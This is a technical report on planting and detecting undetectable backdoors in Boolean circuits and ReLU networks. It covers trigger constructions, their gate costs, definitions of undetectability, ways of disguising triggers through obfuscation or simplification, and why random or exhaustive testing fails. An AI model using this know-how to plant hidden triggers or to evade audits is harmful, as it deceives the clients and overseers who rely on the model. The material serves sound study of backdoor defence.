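# Undetectable backdoors in Boolean circuits and learning models: constructions and size overheads

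## Circuits, trigger regions and what "undetectable" means

A backdoor in a computer program or machine-learning model is a deliberate change that makes it give a chosen output on certain inputs while behaving normally on all others. Cryptographers have worried about backdoors in their own algorithms for decades, and since 2022 a small body of theoretical work has addressed backdoors in trained models. The questions are how much a backdoor adds to a model's size and whether someone who tests the model or reads it line by line can detect it. Boolean circuits are convenient for studying both questions because every part can be counted and the circuits are general enough for results about them to be relevant to neural networks.

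### Circuits and the functions they compute

A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number n of input bits and passes them through gates to compute one or more output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate outputs the opposite of its single input. Wires run only from the inputs towards the outputs. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, which determines how long evaluation takes if every gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready.

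A function from n bits to one bit is a table with 2^n rows, and many different circuits compute the same table. For example, exclusive or outputs 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) computes it with four gates, while (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x) uses five. Both have depth 3. Adding two NOT gates in a row to any wire changes the circuit but not the table, so every function has infinitely many circuits. Feeding inputs to a circuit reveals only its table, so someone with the wiring diagram may notice things that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

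### Neural networks as circuits

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with two input bits x and y can compute r = ReLU(x + y − 1).

| x | y | r (x AND y) | x + y − r (x OR y) | 1 − x (NOT x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
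| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are only weighted sums, which the next layer of a network computes anyway. Stacking such pieces gives a network for any circuit. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses two formulas that hold for all numbers: max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a). On bits, max is OR and min is AND.

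A network can also be converted into a circuit, with some rounding. Suppose a network takes inputs between 0 and 1 and can magnify a change in its input by at most a factor of L. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a circuit given only the first k binary digits of each input can reproduce the network's output to within L/2^k, using a number of gates polynomial in the size of the network, the number of inputs and k. Converting a circuit back into a network on real-valued inputs also introduces a small error, because a binary digit jumps between 0 and 1 as the input varies, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. Theorems about circuits therefore carry over to networks, though polynomial growth can still be large, and a network compiled from a circuit need not resemble one produced by training.

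### Base circuit, trigger region, backdoored circuit

The base circuit C is the circuit before anyone changes it. The trigger region R is the set of inputs on which the changed circuit is to behave differently, and the trigger test T is a subcircuit that outputs 1 exactly on R. The backdoored circuit C' gives a chosen output b on the trigger region and agrees with the base circuit everywhere else:

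C'(x) = b if T(x) = 1, and C'(x) = C(x) if T(x) = 0.

The simplest trigger region is a subcube, the set of inputs that have prescribed values on k chosen bits. It contains a fraction 2^-k of all inputs, so with k = 30 about one input in a billion is a trigger. A trigger need not look odd, since the k bits could encode the last digits of the income or loan amount on a loan application.

A tiny trigger region can also lie close to every input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate this with a checksum. They divide the input's coordinates into k groups and draw a secret string of k bits. An input passes the trigger test if the parity of the signs in every group matches the corresponding secret bit. A given input passes with probability 2^-k over the choice of the string, but anyone who knows the string can make any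 input pass by flipping at most one sign per group. Their formal definition of a backdoor therefore includes one algorithm that produces the backdoored model and a secret key, and another, Activate, that uses the key to turn a given input into a nearby trigger.

### The client's four questions

The theory grew out of a worry about outsourcing. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy checks on held-back data. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which few bits of an application to alter so that the classifier approves the loan. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, tell a similar story about a tax office, and add a variant in which the supplier keeps secret lists of people whom the model always clears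 or always flags. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that widely used foundation models come from only a few laboratories, so most users are in the bank's position.

A client in that position might ask any of four questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Does this model have a backdoor?
2. Where is its trigger region?
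3. Is this particular input a trigger?
4. Can the client get rid of the behaviour without answering any of these?

A client can sometimes detect a backdoor without being able to find an input that triggers it. In one construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger test checks a digital signature. A client who reads the model may well recognise this check, but cannot produce an input that passes it without forging a signature. Conversely, a client who has the base circuit for reference and finds even one input on which the two circuits differ knows that someone has changed the model.

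A client is better placed to detect a backdoor when checking a particular input than when checking the model alone. A supplier has to use a backdoor to profit from it, and the client then has the trigger to examine. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on this run-time version of the problem because deciding whether a model has a backdoor without an input to examine can be infeasible.

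It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In the tax-office paper, Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Their arithmetic example is a program that should add numbers modulo some fixed number but errs on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, one draws a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. Even if each of the three calls errs with probability 15%, all three are right at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many draws of u is almost always correct. No one learns which inputs the program gets wrong. Doing the same for a trained model requires an assumption about the true labels, for instance that they are close to a linear function of the input, and it is far from clear how often real tasks satisfy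 such an assumption.

### What the examiner can see

An examiner with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as with a model behind a web service. White-box access gives the examiner the full description, meaning every gate and wire of a circuit, or the architecture and every weight of a network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also includes the training data in white-box access. A guarantee against white-box examiners is stronger because they can run the model on any input, and so can do everything a black-box examiner can. Much of the literature on attacks uses these two terms for what the attacker can see, but here they always refer to what the examiner can see.

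Kalavasis and colleagues describe a naive backdoor that illustrates how much the two kinds of access differ. The model compares the least significant bits of the input with a stored password. If the password is a random 128-bit string, an examiner who makes 2^60 queries has at most a 2^-68 chance of finding it. An examiner who opens the file can read the password and then trigger the backdoor at will.

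### Undetectability as a comparison of two distributions

Given unlimited time, a client who had the base circuit could compare it with the delivered circuit on all 2^n inputs. The theory therefore limits the examiner to polynomial time, which means a number of steps below some fixed power of n, such as n^3 or n^50, but not 2^n. Here n is no longer the input length but a security parameter, which can be thought of as the length of the secret key.

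The definition must also specify how small the chance of success has to be. A function of n is negligible if, for every fixed power c, it eventually drops below 1/n^c. Thus 1/2^n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not. This threshold is used because a polynomial-time examiner can make any polynomial number of attempts. An event with probability 1/n^10 will probably occur within n^11 attempts, while an event with negligible probability remains negligibly likely over any polynomial number of attempts.

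Now let Train be the honest training procedure and Backdoor the dishonest one. Both use randomness, so each defines a probability distribution over models. An examiner is an algorithm A that receives a model h, either as a description or as something to query, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

| Pr[A(h) = 1 for h from Train] − Pr[A(h) = 1 for h from Backdoor] |.

If a fair coin flip determines which of the two procedures supplies the model, an examiner with advantage a can guess the source correctly with probability (1 + a)/2, so an examiner with zero advantage does no better than chance. The backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time examiner has negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues gave this definition in 2022, and most later work uses it.

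The word "every" makes the definition demanding. The bank's accuracy check is an examiner, so if honest training reliably yields accurate models, Backdoor must too, and triggers must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The definition also covers detection methods that nobody has invented yet. Proofs of such a strong guarantee rely on unproved assumptions, typically that no polynomial-time algorithm can forge signatures, or that none can find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, and the guarantee is lost if the assumption behind it fails.

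Statistical undetectability drops the limit on computing power. It uses the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum, over all models, of the absolute difference between their two probabilities (an integral when the weights are continuous). This distance equals the largest advantage any examiner can have, however long it runs. Bogdanov and colleagues require it to tend to zero, and achieve this for networks whose first layer multiplies n inputs by a random matrix with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The distance is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This tends to zero as n grows but is not negligible, and they also give a fast test whose advantage is of this order. For m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, it would be around one in a hundred. Their definition holds against unlimited computation but allows a small advantage that the computational definition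 forbids, so it is not simply a stronger form of the computational one.

A backdoored model can be nearly the same as an honest one because honest models in this setting also contain the special inputs, which are pairs that the model maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently find such a pair by studying the model. Only the dishonest trainer has a key to the model, because that trainer draws the secret first and then a matrix to fit it, and so does not have to search.

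Undetectability is a relation between two ways of making models. A single circuit's backdoor can't meaningfully be called undetectable, because for any single circuit there is an algorithm with the right answer already written into it. Kalavasis and colleagues face this problem when they consider hiding a trigger behind a logical formula that is hard to satisfy. Some algorithm has a satisfying assignment for that formula built in and needs only to check it, so they have to draw the secret at random instead. Christiano and colleagues give a related example. Suppose that every honest function outputs 1 on exactly one input, chosen at random, and a dishonest trainer moves the 1 to another random input. The result is still a function with a single 1 in a random place, so no inspection of it, however long, could reveal the tampering.

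Whether a backdoor is undetectable therefore depends on what counts as an honest model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that the early white-box theorems concern networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the examiner a natural null hypothesis. The weights of a pre-trained model follow no distribution that anyone can write down. Kalavasis and colleagues get their much more general result by assuming that the honest trainer also runs every model through an obfuscator, a program that rewrites a circuit to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such honest models contrived. This criticism is partly fair, because a client who ordered an ordinary network and received an obfuscated one would notice the difference immediately, even though they still couldn't tell whether it had a backdoor.

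## Fixing a circuit's output on a chosen region: the construction and its cost in gates

Anyone who has a base circuit C and a trigger test T can build a backdoored circuit without understanding how C works. C and T run on the same input, and one to three gates per output bit combine their results. Nearly all the added gates are therefore in the trigger test, and testing for a subcube takes very few.

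From here on, we count only AND and OR gates when measuring size and depth. Rossman and Li (2019) use this convention in *DeMorgan Circuits and Formulas* and note that including NOT gates changes the count by at most a factor of two. Derivations without a named source are the report's own.

### Joining the trigger test to the base circuit

To force the output to 1 on the trigger region, take

C'(x) = C(x) OR T(x).

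On the trigger region, T outputs 1, so the OR gate outputs 1 whatever C outputs. Everywhere else, T outputs 0, so the OR gate outputs C(x). Similarly, C(x) AND NOT T(x) forces the output to 0 on the trigger region and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Either way, combining C and T takes one gate.

A designer may want the circuit to follow a second circuit D on the trigger region instead of giving a constant. That takes a selector:

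C'(x) = (T(x) AND D(x)) OR (NOT T(x) AND C(x)).

The selector has three gates, and the one-gate versions are special cases where D is constant. If D always outputs 1, the selector reduces to T OR (NOT T AND C), which equals C OR T. If D always outputs 0, it reduces to NOT T AND C.

*Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) gives a short proof that a general selector needs at least three gates. A selector depends on three signals, so it needs at least two gates. If it had only two, one of the signals would feed the output gate directly, and setting that signal to 0 (for an AND gate) or 1 (for an OR gate) would fix the output. But no single signal can fix a selector's output. The paper also shows that a circuit choosing among N = 2^j behaviours according to j address bits needs at least 2N + j − 2 gates, so choosing among 16 behaviours takes at least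 34. The best known construction uses 2N gates plus a term of order √N.

### The price of a subcube

Suppose the trigger region is a subcube that prescribes values for k bits. A bit whose prescribed value is 1 goes into the trigger test as it is, and a bit whose prescribed value is 0 goes in through a NOT gate. T is then the AND of k signals. Each two-input AND gate turns two signals into one, so getting from k signals down to one takes k − 1 gates. Arranged like a knockout tournament, they finish in ⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. With the joining gate included,

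size(C') = size(C) + k, and depth(C') ≤ max(depth(C), ⌈log₂ k⌉) + 1.

The depth takes this form because C and T can run in parallel. If C is at least as deep as T, the backdoor adds one level.

Counting the NOT gates barely changes the total, because one can OR together all the bits whose prescribed value is 0 and negate the result once. This takes a single NOT and the same total number of AND and OR gates, though it may add one level to the circuit.

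A trigger test for a subcube that depends on k input bits needs at least k − 1 two-input gates. Savage shows this in *Circuit Complexity II* by counting wires. A circuit with g two-input gates has at most 2g wires leading into gates. Each of the k input bits supplies at least one of these wires, and so does every gate except the last. Hence k + g − 1 ≤ 2g, so g ≥ k − 1. The circuit also needs at least log₂ k levels, because a gate at level d can depend on at most 2^d input bits.

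The cost grows by one gate for each prescribed bit, while the region halves each time. This is why rare triggers are cheap.

### A four-input example, and a large one

Let a lender's circuit C have four input bits a, b, c and d. It approves a loan when a and b are both 1, regardless of c and d, so C = a AND b, which takes one gate. The trigger region is the subcube c = d = 1, so T = c AND d. The outputs depend only on whether a and b are both 1 and whether c and d are both 1, so four rows cover all 16 inputs.

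| a and b | c and d | Number of inputs | C | T | C OR T | C AND NOT T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not both 1 | not both 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not both 1 | both 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| both 1 | not both 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

Bold entries differ from the base circuit. Forcing approval changes the output on three of the four inputs in the region, because the base circuit already approves the fourth. Forcing refusal changes the output only on that fourth input. Both backdoored circuits have three gates, two more than the base circuit, which matches the formula for k = 2. Three is the minimum because both outputs depend on all four bits.

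If the base circuit has a billion gates and one output bit, and the trigger prescribes 128 bits, the trigger test has 127 gates in 7 levels. The joining gate brings the total to 1,000,000,128 gates, an increase of about 0.000013%. If the base circuit is 500 levels deep, the backdoored one has 501 levels.

### More output bits and a second circuit

A circuit with m output bits still needs only one trigger test, because every output can use the same T. Each output bit needs one joining gate, an OR where the designer wants a 1 and an AND NOT where the designer wants a 0. This adds at most k − 1 + m gates to the base circuit and leaves the depth bound unchanged. For example, a classifier that outputs one of 1,024 classes as a 10-bit number needs 137 extra gates for a 128-bit trigger that always produces the same class.

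Making the output match a second circuit D on the trigger region takes more gates. Each output bit needs a selector, so the overhead is at most size(D) + k − 1 + 3m, and the depth is at most max(depth(C), depth(D), ⌈log₂ k⌉) + 2. However, D only has to be correct on the trigger region, where k of its input bits are fixed, so the designer can replace those bits with constants and simplify. AND with 0 is 0, AND with 1 equals the other input, OR with 1 is 1, and OR with 0 equals the other input. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) proves that this simplification removes at least one gate for every wire leading out of a constant, unless the whole circuit reduces to a constant.

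Often the designer does not need a second circuit. If the desired output is the one C would give to a slightly different input, such as the same loan application with a higher income, the designer can override j of the input bits whenever T outputs 1, using one gate per overridden bit. This adds k − 1 + j gates, regardless of the size of C. It also increases the depth by up to ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1, because the overridden bits depend on T's output.

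### Could a cleverer construction be cheaper?

For a single output bit, the plain construction adds k gates, and any method that works for every base circuit must add at least k − 1 gates in some cases. Let C be the circuit that always outputs 0, which needs no gates. Forcing its output to 1 on a subcube turns it into T, which depends on k bits and so needs k − 1 gates.

If C is not constant and ignores the trigger bits, as in the lending example, even that one gate cannot be saved. Suppose we take the smallest circuit for C OR T and set the trigger bits one at a time, giving the first k − 1 their prescribed values and the last the opposite value. Before each step the function still depends on the bit about to be set, so at least one gate takes it as input. A gate with a constant input can be removed, so the k steps remove at least k gates. At the end T outputs 0, so the remaining circuit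 computes C and is at least as large as the smallest circuit for C. The smallest backdoored circuit therefore has at least k more gates than the smallest base circuit, and the plain construction adds exactly k. The 2025 paper by Carmosino and colleagues proves a more general version that also covers other ways of attaching new input bits to a circuit.

These bounds compare the smallest possible circuits. Real circuits are rarely that small, so a builder could often hide the increase by simplifying another part of C.

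### When the smallest circuit shrinks

When C uses the trigger bits, a backdoor can reduce the minimum circuit size, sometimes dramatically. For example, a tax program might have an enormous module for one rare kind of trust. If someone changes the program so that such trusts never owe anything, the module becomes unnecessary.

An extreme version has 64 input bits. Let C output 1 exactly when 30 chosen bits have their prescribed values and a function h of the other 34 bits is 1. Most functions of n bits need on the order of 2^n/n gates, which is about 500 million for 34 bits. If h is one of these, the base circuit is at least that large, because fixing the 30 bits leaves a circuit for h. Forcing the output to 0 on the subcube affects only about one input in a billion, but the resulting function is 0 everywhere and needs no gates. The plain construction would still add its 30 gates and keep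 the whole base circuit.

When k = n, the region is a single input, or one row of the truth table. *A Simple Constructive Bound on Circuit Size Change Under Truth Table Perturbation* (Krinkin, 2026) shows that changing one row changes the size of the smallest circuit by at most n gates. The construction above adds at most n gates, and the size cannot fall by more than n because the same construction can undo the change. Changing d rows therefore changes the size by at most n·d. For every n, some one-row change comes within one gate of the one-row limit, since the constant 0 needs no gates, the AND of n bits needs n − 1, and the two functions differ only on the all-ones input.

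Krinkin also measured how much changing one row usually changes the minimum size of a four-input function. Four-input functions fall into 222 classes if we group those that differ only in the order or negation of their inputs or in the negation of their output, and Krinkin had exact minimum sizes for 220 of these classes. In the 987 cases where changing one row turns a function in one class into a function in another, the sizes were equal 30% of the time and differed by one gate another 42% of the time. The largest difference was four gates, which occurred in seven cases, always between a function that needs three gates and one that needs seven.

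In one of those pairs, the function that outputs 1 only on 0111 needs three gates, and the function that outputs 1 on both 0111 and 1000 needs seven. A client who receives both circuits and knows that one is honest can't tell which from their sizes. Someone may have added a trigger at 1000 to the small circuit, or the large circuit may be the original and someone suppressed its correct output at 1000. The client can identify the honest circuit only by knowing what the function should output at 1000.

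### Other trigger regions

The number of gates in a trigger test depends much more on the region's shape than on how many inputs it contains. Testing for a subcube of 2^(n−k) inputs takes k − 1 gates, but testing for the same inputs one at a time would take n gates per input.

| Trigger region | Inputs in the region | Gates in the trigger test |
|---|---|---|
| Subcube prescribing k bits | 2^(n−k) | exactly k − 1 |
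| Union of r such subcubes | at most r·2^(n−k) | at most rk − 1 |
| Parity checks on k groups of bits | 2^(n−k) | at most 3n − 2k − 1 |
| Hamming ball of radius 1 | n + 1 | at most about 2n |
| Hamming ball of any radius | depends on the radius | at most about 7n |
| Arbitrary set | any number | up to the order of 2^n/n |

The parity checks are a version of Goldwasser and colleagues' checksum for binary inputs. Computing the exclusive or of n bits takes 3(n − 1) gates, so splitting the n bits into k groups and computing each group's parity takes 3(n − k). Combining the k results takes another k − 1. With n = 1,000 and k = 30, the parity checks need 2,939 gates, while a subcube containing equally many inputs needs 29. The extra gates give the designer a region with a trigger within 30 bit flips of every input.

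A Hamming ball contains all inputs that differ from a chosen centre in at most r bits. It is a natural choice for a trigger that should include anything closely resembling a given picture. The membership test first marks the bits that differ from the centre, which requires only NOT gates, then counts the marks and compares the total with r. According to *Simplifier* (Averkov, Emdin and colleagues, 2025), counting n bits takes at most 7n gates with AND, OR and NOT, or 4.5n if every two-input gate is available, plus terms that grow more slowly than n. The comparison adds few gates because the total has only about log₂ n binary digits. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the test needs roughly 5,500 AND, OR and NOT gates.

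It is not clear how far these figures can be reduced. *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (2021) gives 2.5n as the best lower bound for counting when every two-input gate is available, and 5n as the size of the obvious construction from adders. Testing for one particular radius can take fewer gates than a full count. With radius 1, for instance, the test only has to check whether two or more bits differ from the centre. The n bits that mark these differences can be arranged in a square grid, and the bits in each row and each column ORed together. Any two 1s lie in different rows or different columns, so the test then checks whether at least two rows or at least two columns contain a 1. The row and column ORs take about 2n gates, and the final check involves only about √n rows and √n columns.

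An arbitrary set may have no structure that simplifies the membership test. Checking the input against a list of the set's members takes about n gates per member. For large sets, a better method is to split the truth table on the first input bit, build a circuit for each half in the same way, and use the selector to choose between them. Rossman and Li show that this takes at most 3(2^n − 1) gates. They also show that the total falls to the order of 2^n/n if the splitting stops a few bits early and the circuit computes every possible function of the remaining bits once and shares the results. Oleg Lupanov published this method in 1958. Claude Shannon had already shown in 1949, by counting circuits, that almost all functions need this many gates. Ignoring constant factors, listing uses fewer gates for sets of fewer than 2^n/n² inputs. With n = 30, that is about 1.2 million inputs out of a billion.

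If the trigger region can be any set of inputs, any circuit is a backdoored version of any other, because the region can be the set of inputs on which they disagree. The idea of a backdoor is therefore meaningful only when the region is small or simple enough for the backdoor's owner to use.

### The same construction in a ReLU network

In a ReLU network a single unit can test for a subcube of binary inputs. The AND of two bits was ReLU(x + y − 1), and the same idea works for k bits. Let s be the number of trigger bits that have their prescribed values. This is a weighted sum plus a constant, because a bit x whose prescribed value is 1 contributes x and a bit whose prescribed value is 0 contributes 1 − x. Then

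t = ReLU(s − (k − 1))

is 1 if all k bits match. If even one does not, s is at most k − 1 and t is exactly 0. For k = 128, one unit with 128 weights of +1 or −1 and a constant replaces 127 AND gates.

Suppose the network's output y lies between 0 and 1. One more unit can then force the output to 0 on the trigger region by computing ReLU(y − t), or to 1 using 1 − ReLU(1 − y − t). Both expressions equal y when t = 0, so the output is unchanged on every other binary input. In a deep network without shortcuts between layers, each later layer also needs one unit to carry t forward. Since t is never negative, ReLU(t) = t, so these units pass it on unchanged.

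Counting takes few units in a ReLU network because each unit already sums its inputs. If s is now the number of the n input bits that match the centre, then ReLU(s − (n − r − 1)) − ReLU(s − (n − r)) is 1 when at most r bits differ from the centre and 0 otherwise. Two units can therefore test for a Hamming ball of any radius, although each needs n weights.

If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the unit for a subcube computes t = max(0, 1 − δ), where δ is the total distance of the k inputs from their prescribed values. For example, if k = 128 and each input is off by 0.005, then δ = 0.64 and t = 0.36, so the backdoor is only partly active. Larger weights narrow the zone where the backdoor is partly active but cannot remove it, because the output of a ReLU network is a continuous function of its inputs.

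*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020) shows that, for particular trained networks, adding one ReLU unit can change the output at a chosen input without changing it at all on a finite verification set.

### What a reader can find, and what a simplifier does

The plain construction is easy to detect. Someone who traces the circuit back from the output finds a gate with the whole base circuit on one side and a small tree of AND gates on the other. The leaves of the tree are the trigger bits, and the NOT gates show which of them have to be 0, so together they specify the entire trigger region. A program can do this search in a circuit of a billion gates, because it only has to find a small subcircuit that reads only input bits and joins the rest at a single gate.

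A reader who suspects that T tests a particular set of bits can check by substituting values for them. If all of them are set to their prescribed values, T equals 1 and the billion gates simplify to a constant. Setting only one of them to the wrong value makes T equal to 0, which removes the trigger test and leaves the base circuit with that bit fixed.

Finding such a tree does not prove that anyone tampered with the circuit, because honest circuits contain rare special cases too. In the lending example, the backdoored circuit is (a AND b) OR (c AND d). It is impossible to tell from the circuit alone which term is the lending policy and which is the backdoor.

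A builder can make the tree harder to find by adding redundant gates and interweaving it with the base circuit. Some of this redundancy is removed by circuit simplifiers, programs used mainly in chip design and verification to find a smaller circuit that computes the same function. The simplifier built by Averkov and colleagues deletes gates whose output nothing uses, merges gates that compute the same thing, and then replaces small three-input subcircuits whenever its database contains a smaller equivalent. It examines at most two such subcircuits per gate, so a pass is fast. The program shrank a collection of practical and hand-made circuits by 30% on average, and another collection that a leading tool had already simplified by 4%. In a circuit of a billion gates, a 4% reduction is 40 million gates, far more than the backdoor's 128.

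A correct simplifier, however powerful, cannot remove a backdoor, because it must preserve the circuit's output on every input, including those that trigger the backdoor. It can only remove gates that don't affect the output on any input.

Simplifying the circuit can remove the evidence of a backdoor. Suppose a lender approves a loan only if three conditions a, b and c all hold, and a backdoor forces approval whenever a and b hold. The plain construction yields (a AND b AND c) OR (a AND b), and a reader might notice the odd second part. The smallest equivalent circuit, a AND b, looks like an ordinary policy that is slightly more lenient than the one the lender asked for. The same happens if 30 conditions replace a and b, although the region then contains only one input in a billion.

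Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*, give a set of local simplification rules for AND, OR and NOT that always reduce a given circuit to the same final form, regardless of the order in which they are applied. This helps an examiner because a builder cannot hinder simplification by arranging for the rules to apply in a particular order. However, two different circuits for the same function may still end in different final forms, so local rules do not remove every difference a builder could use to disguise a circuit.

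Full minimisation would accomplish more, at least when the base circuit ignores the trigger bits. In that case, the 2025 paper by Carmosino and colleagues implies that every smallest backdoored circuit keeps those bits in separate small trees. Each tree contains only trigger bits, uses each of them once and joins the rest of the circuit at a single gate. A perfect minimiser would therefore undo any disguise and expose the trigger bits. The theorem does not apply when the base circuit uses the trigger bits, as the example with three conditions shows.

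Perfect minimisation is infeasible for circuits of any practical size. Averkov and colleagues point out that it would decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1, since a circuit that never does would shrink to the constant 0. This is the satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm for it is fast on all circuits. Even tiny cases are hard. Krinkin's count omits two classes of four-input functions because the search for a nine-gate circuit ran out of time.

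A perfect minimiser, which replaces every circuit with the alphabetically first among the smallest circuits for its function, would also help the builder. Its output depends only on the function, so it carries no trace of how anyone built the original, including whether the base circuit and trigger test were separate. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a close relative of this program as an inefficient form of indistinguishability obfuscation, a rewriting that makes equal-size circuits for the same function impossible to tell apart efficiently. To hide a trigger test in practice, a builder needs an efficient substitute for such a program, a test that checks for a secret key and so is useless to a reader who finds it, or a formula in which all the altered gates look ordinary.

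## What testing and exhaustive certification can establish

Instead of tracing a billion gates, a client can run the circuit and look for wrong outputs. The chance of finding a backdoor this way depends on the size of the trigger region and on how the client chooses the tests.

### Random tests

Suppose the trigger region is a subcube that prescribes k bits, and the client draws every test input uniformly at random. One test misses the region with probability 1 − 2^-k. The tests are independent, so the chance that q of them all miss is

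(1 − 2^-k)^q ≈ e^(−q/2^k).

The chance of hitting the region depends only on the ratio of q to 2^k. Since e^-3 is about 0.05, a client who wants a 95% chance of hitting it needs about 3·2^k tests.

| Prescribed bits k | Chance that a million tests all miss | Tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38.5% | 3.1 million |
| 21 | 62.1% | 6.3 million |
| 30 | 99.9% | 3.2 billion |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 3.3 trillion |
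| 128 | practically 100% | 10^39 |

With k = 40, a million tests have about a 1 in 1.1 million chance of hitting the region. As the first two rows illustrate, each gate the builder adds doubles the number of tests the client needs, so twenty more gates multiply that number by about a million. At a million tests per second, 3.3 trillion tests take 38 days, and 10^39 tests take about 3 × 10^25 years.

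Real tests are often less likely to find a trigger than uniformly random ones, because clients tend to test on past data and a builder can prescribe values that rarely occur there. If each of 20 prescribed values appears in one loan application in ten, independently of the others, a past application is a trigger with probability 10^-20, compared with about 10^-6 for a uniformly random one. The client also has to know the right output for each test, and some triggers produce the right output, such as an application that the lender would have approved anyway.

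Passing random tests puts a statistical bound on the error rate. If a fraction p of inputs gave wrong outputs, q random tests would all pass with probability (1 − p)^q, so after q clean tests the client can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/q. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, apply this bound to audits of language models. A million clean tests give a bound of three in a million, which rules out subcubes that prescribe 18 bits or fewer but not smaller ones. The bound also covers only the average error over the inputs the client samples from, which gives little assurance against a backdoor's owner, who chooses inputs deliberately.

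### Choosing the tests more cleverly

People who test chips face the same problem with hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuitry. One tool they use is a covering array, a list of tests that contains every pattern of values on every choice of t input bits. The list can be short because each test contains one pattern for every choice of t bits. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos used covering arrays to test an encryption module with 128 input bits. Eleven tests contain all 32,512 patterns on two bits, and 17,544 tests contain all 366 trillion patterns on eight bits. The eight-bit list triggered every 8-bit Trojan they tried, usually dozens or hundreds of times.

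Covering arrays help most with short patterns. In the same experiments, eleven random tests missed about 5% of the two-bit patterns, but 720 random tests missed about 0.001% of the six-bit ones. For eight-bit patterns, adding up the chances of missing each one shows that about 9,300 random tests, fewer than the published list has, would contain them all with probability 95%.

The factor of 2^k is unavoidable. Any particular k bits have 2^k possible patterns, and each test contains exactly one of them, so covering them all takes at least 2^k tests, which is more than a trillion for k = 40.

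Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either, because until a test lands in the trigger region, the client sees exactly what the base circuit would have output. If the builder chose the k values at random, any strategy with q tests finds the region with probability at most q/2^k. A client who knew which 20 bits the trigger depends on could try a million different patterns on them and find the region 95% of the time, compared with 61.5% for random tests. If the trigger depends on 40 bits, knowing which ones makes almost no difference with a million tests.

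A client who wants certainty and knows nothing about the region's shape has to test every input. Feng and Stiller give the standard argument. If every test passes but even one input remains untested, some circuit agrees with the base circuit on all the tested inputs and differs on that one, so the client cannot yet rule out a backdoor.

Random tests that miss a backdoor's trigger also reveal little about it indirectly. In *Efficient Testing Implies Structured Symmetry*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) characterise the properties of a Boolean function that an efficient algorithm can test from a small random sample of inputs and outputs. These are the properties that depend only on the function's average values over the parts of some simple partition of the inputs. A backdoor confined to a subcube that fixes 40 input bits barely affects such averages. Even on a part containing only a thousandth of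 all inputs, it changes the average by at most about one in a billion.

### Checking a trigger and proving that there is none

A client with white-box access could try to prove from the circuit's description that it has no trigger. Feng and Stiller study how hard this is for language models that might reveal a secret. In their setting, an attacker can submit any prompt up to a fixed length, and a judge, which is also a circuit or a program with a time limit, decides whether the model's output counts as a leak. For a general circuit, the prompt corresponds to the input and a leak to an output that the client's specification forbids.

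If someone supplies a trigger, the client can check it by running the circuit once and applying the judge. For a billion gates, this takes about a billion simple steps. So deciding whether a circuit has a trigger is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

Feng and Stiller prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. They start from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether a formula such as (x OR NOT y OR z) AND (NOT x OR y OR w) has a satisfying assignment, a choice of values for the variables that makes it true. For any such formula, they construct a model that

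1. reads the prompt as a string of 0s and 1s, one for each variable,
2. evaluates the formula on those values, and
3. outputs the secret if the formula is true, and a harmless string otherwise.

This model leaks on some prompt if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. Anyone who could quickly decide whether a model ever leaks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT. The model follows the plain backdoor construction, where the base circuit always gives the harmless output and the formula is the trigger test.

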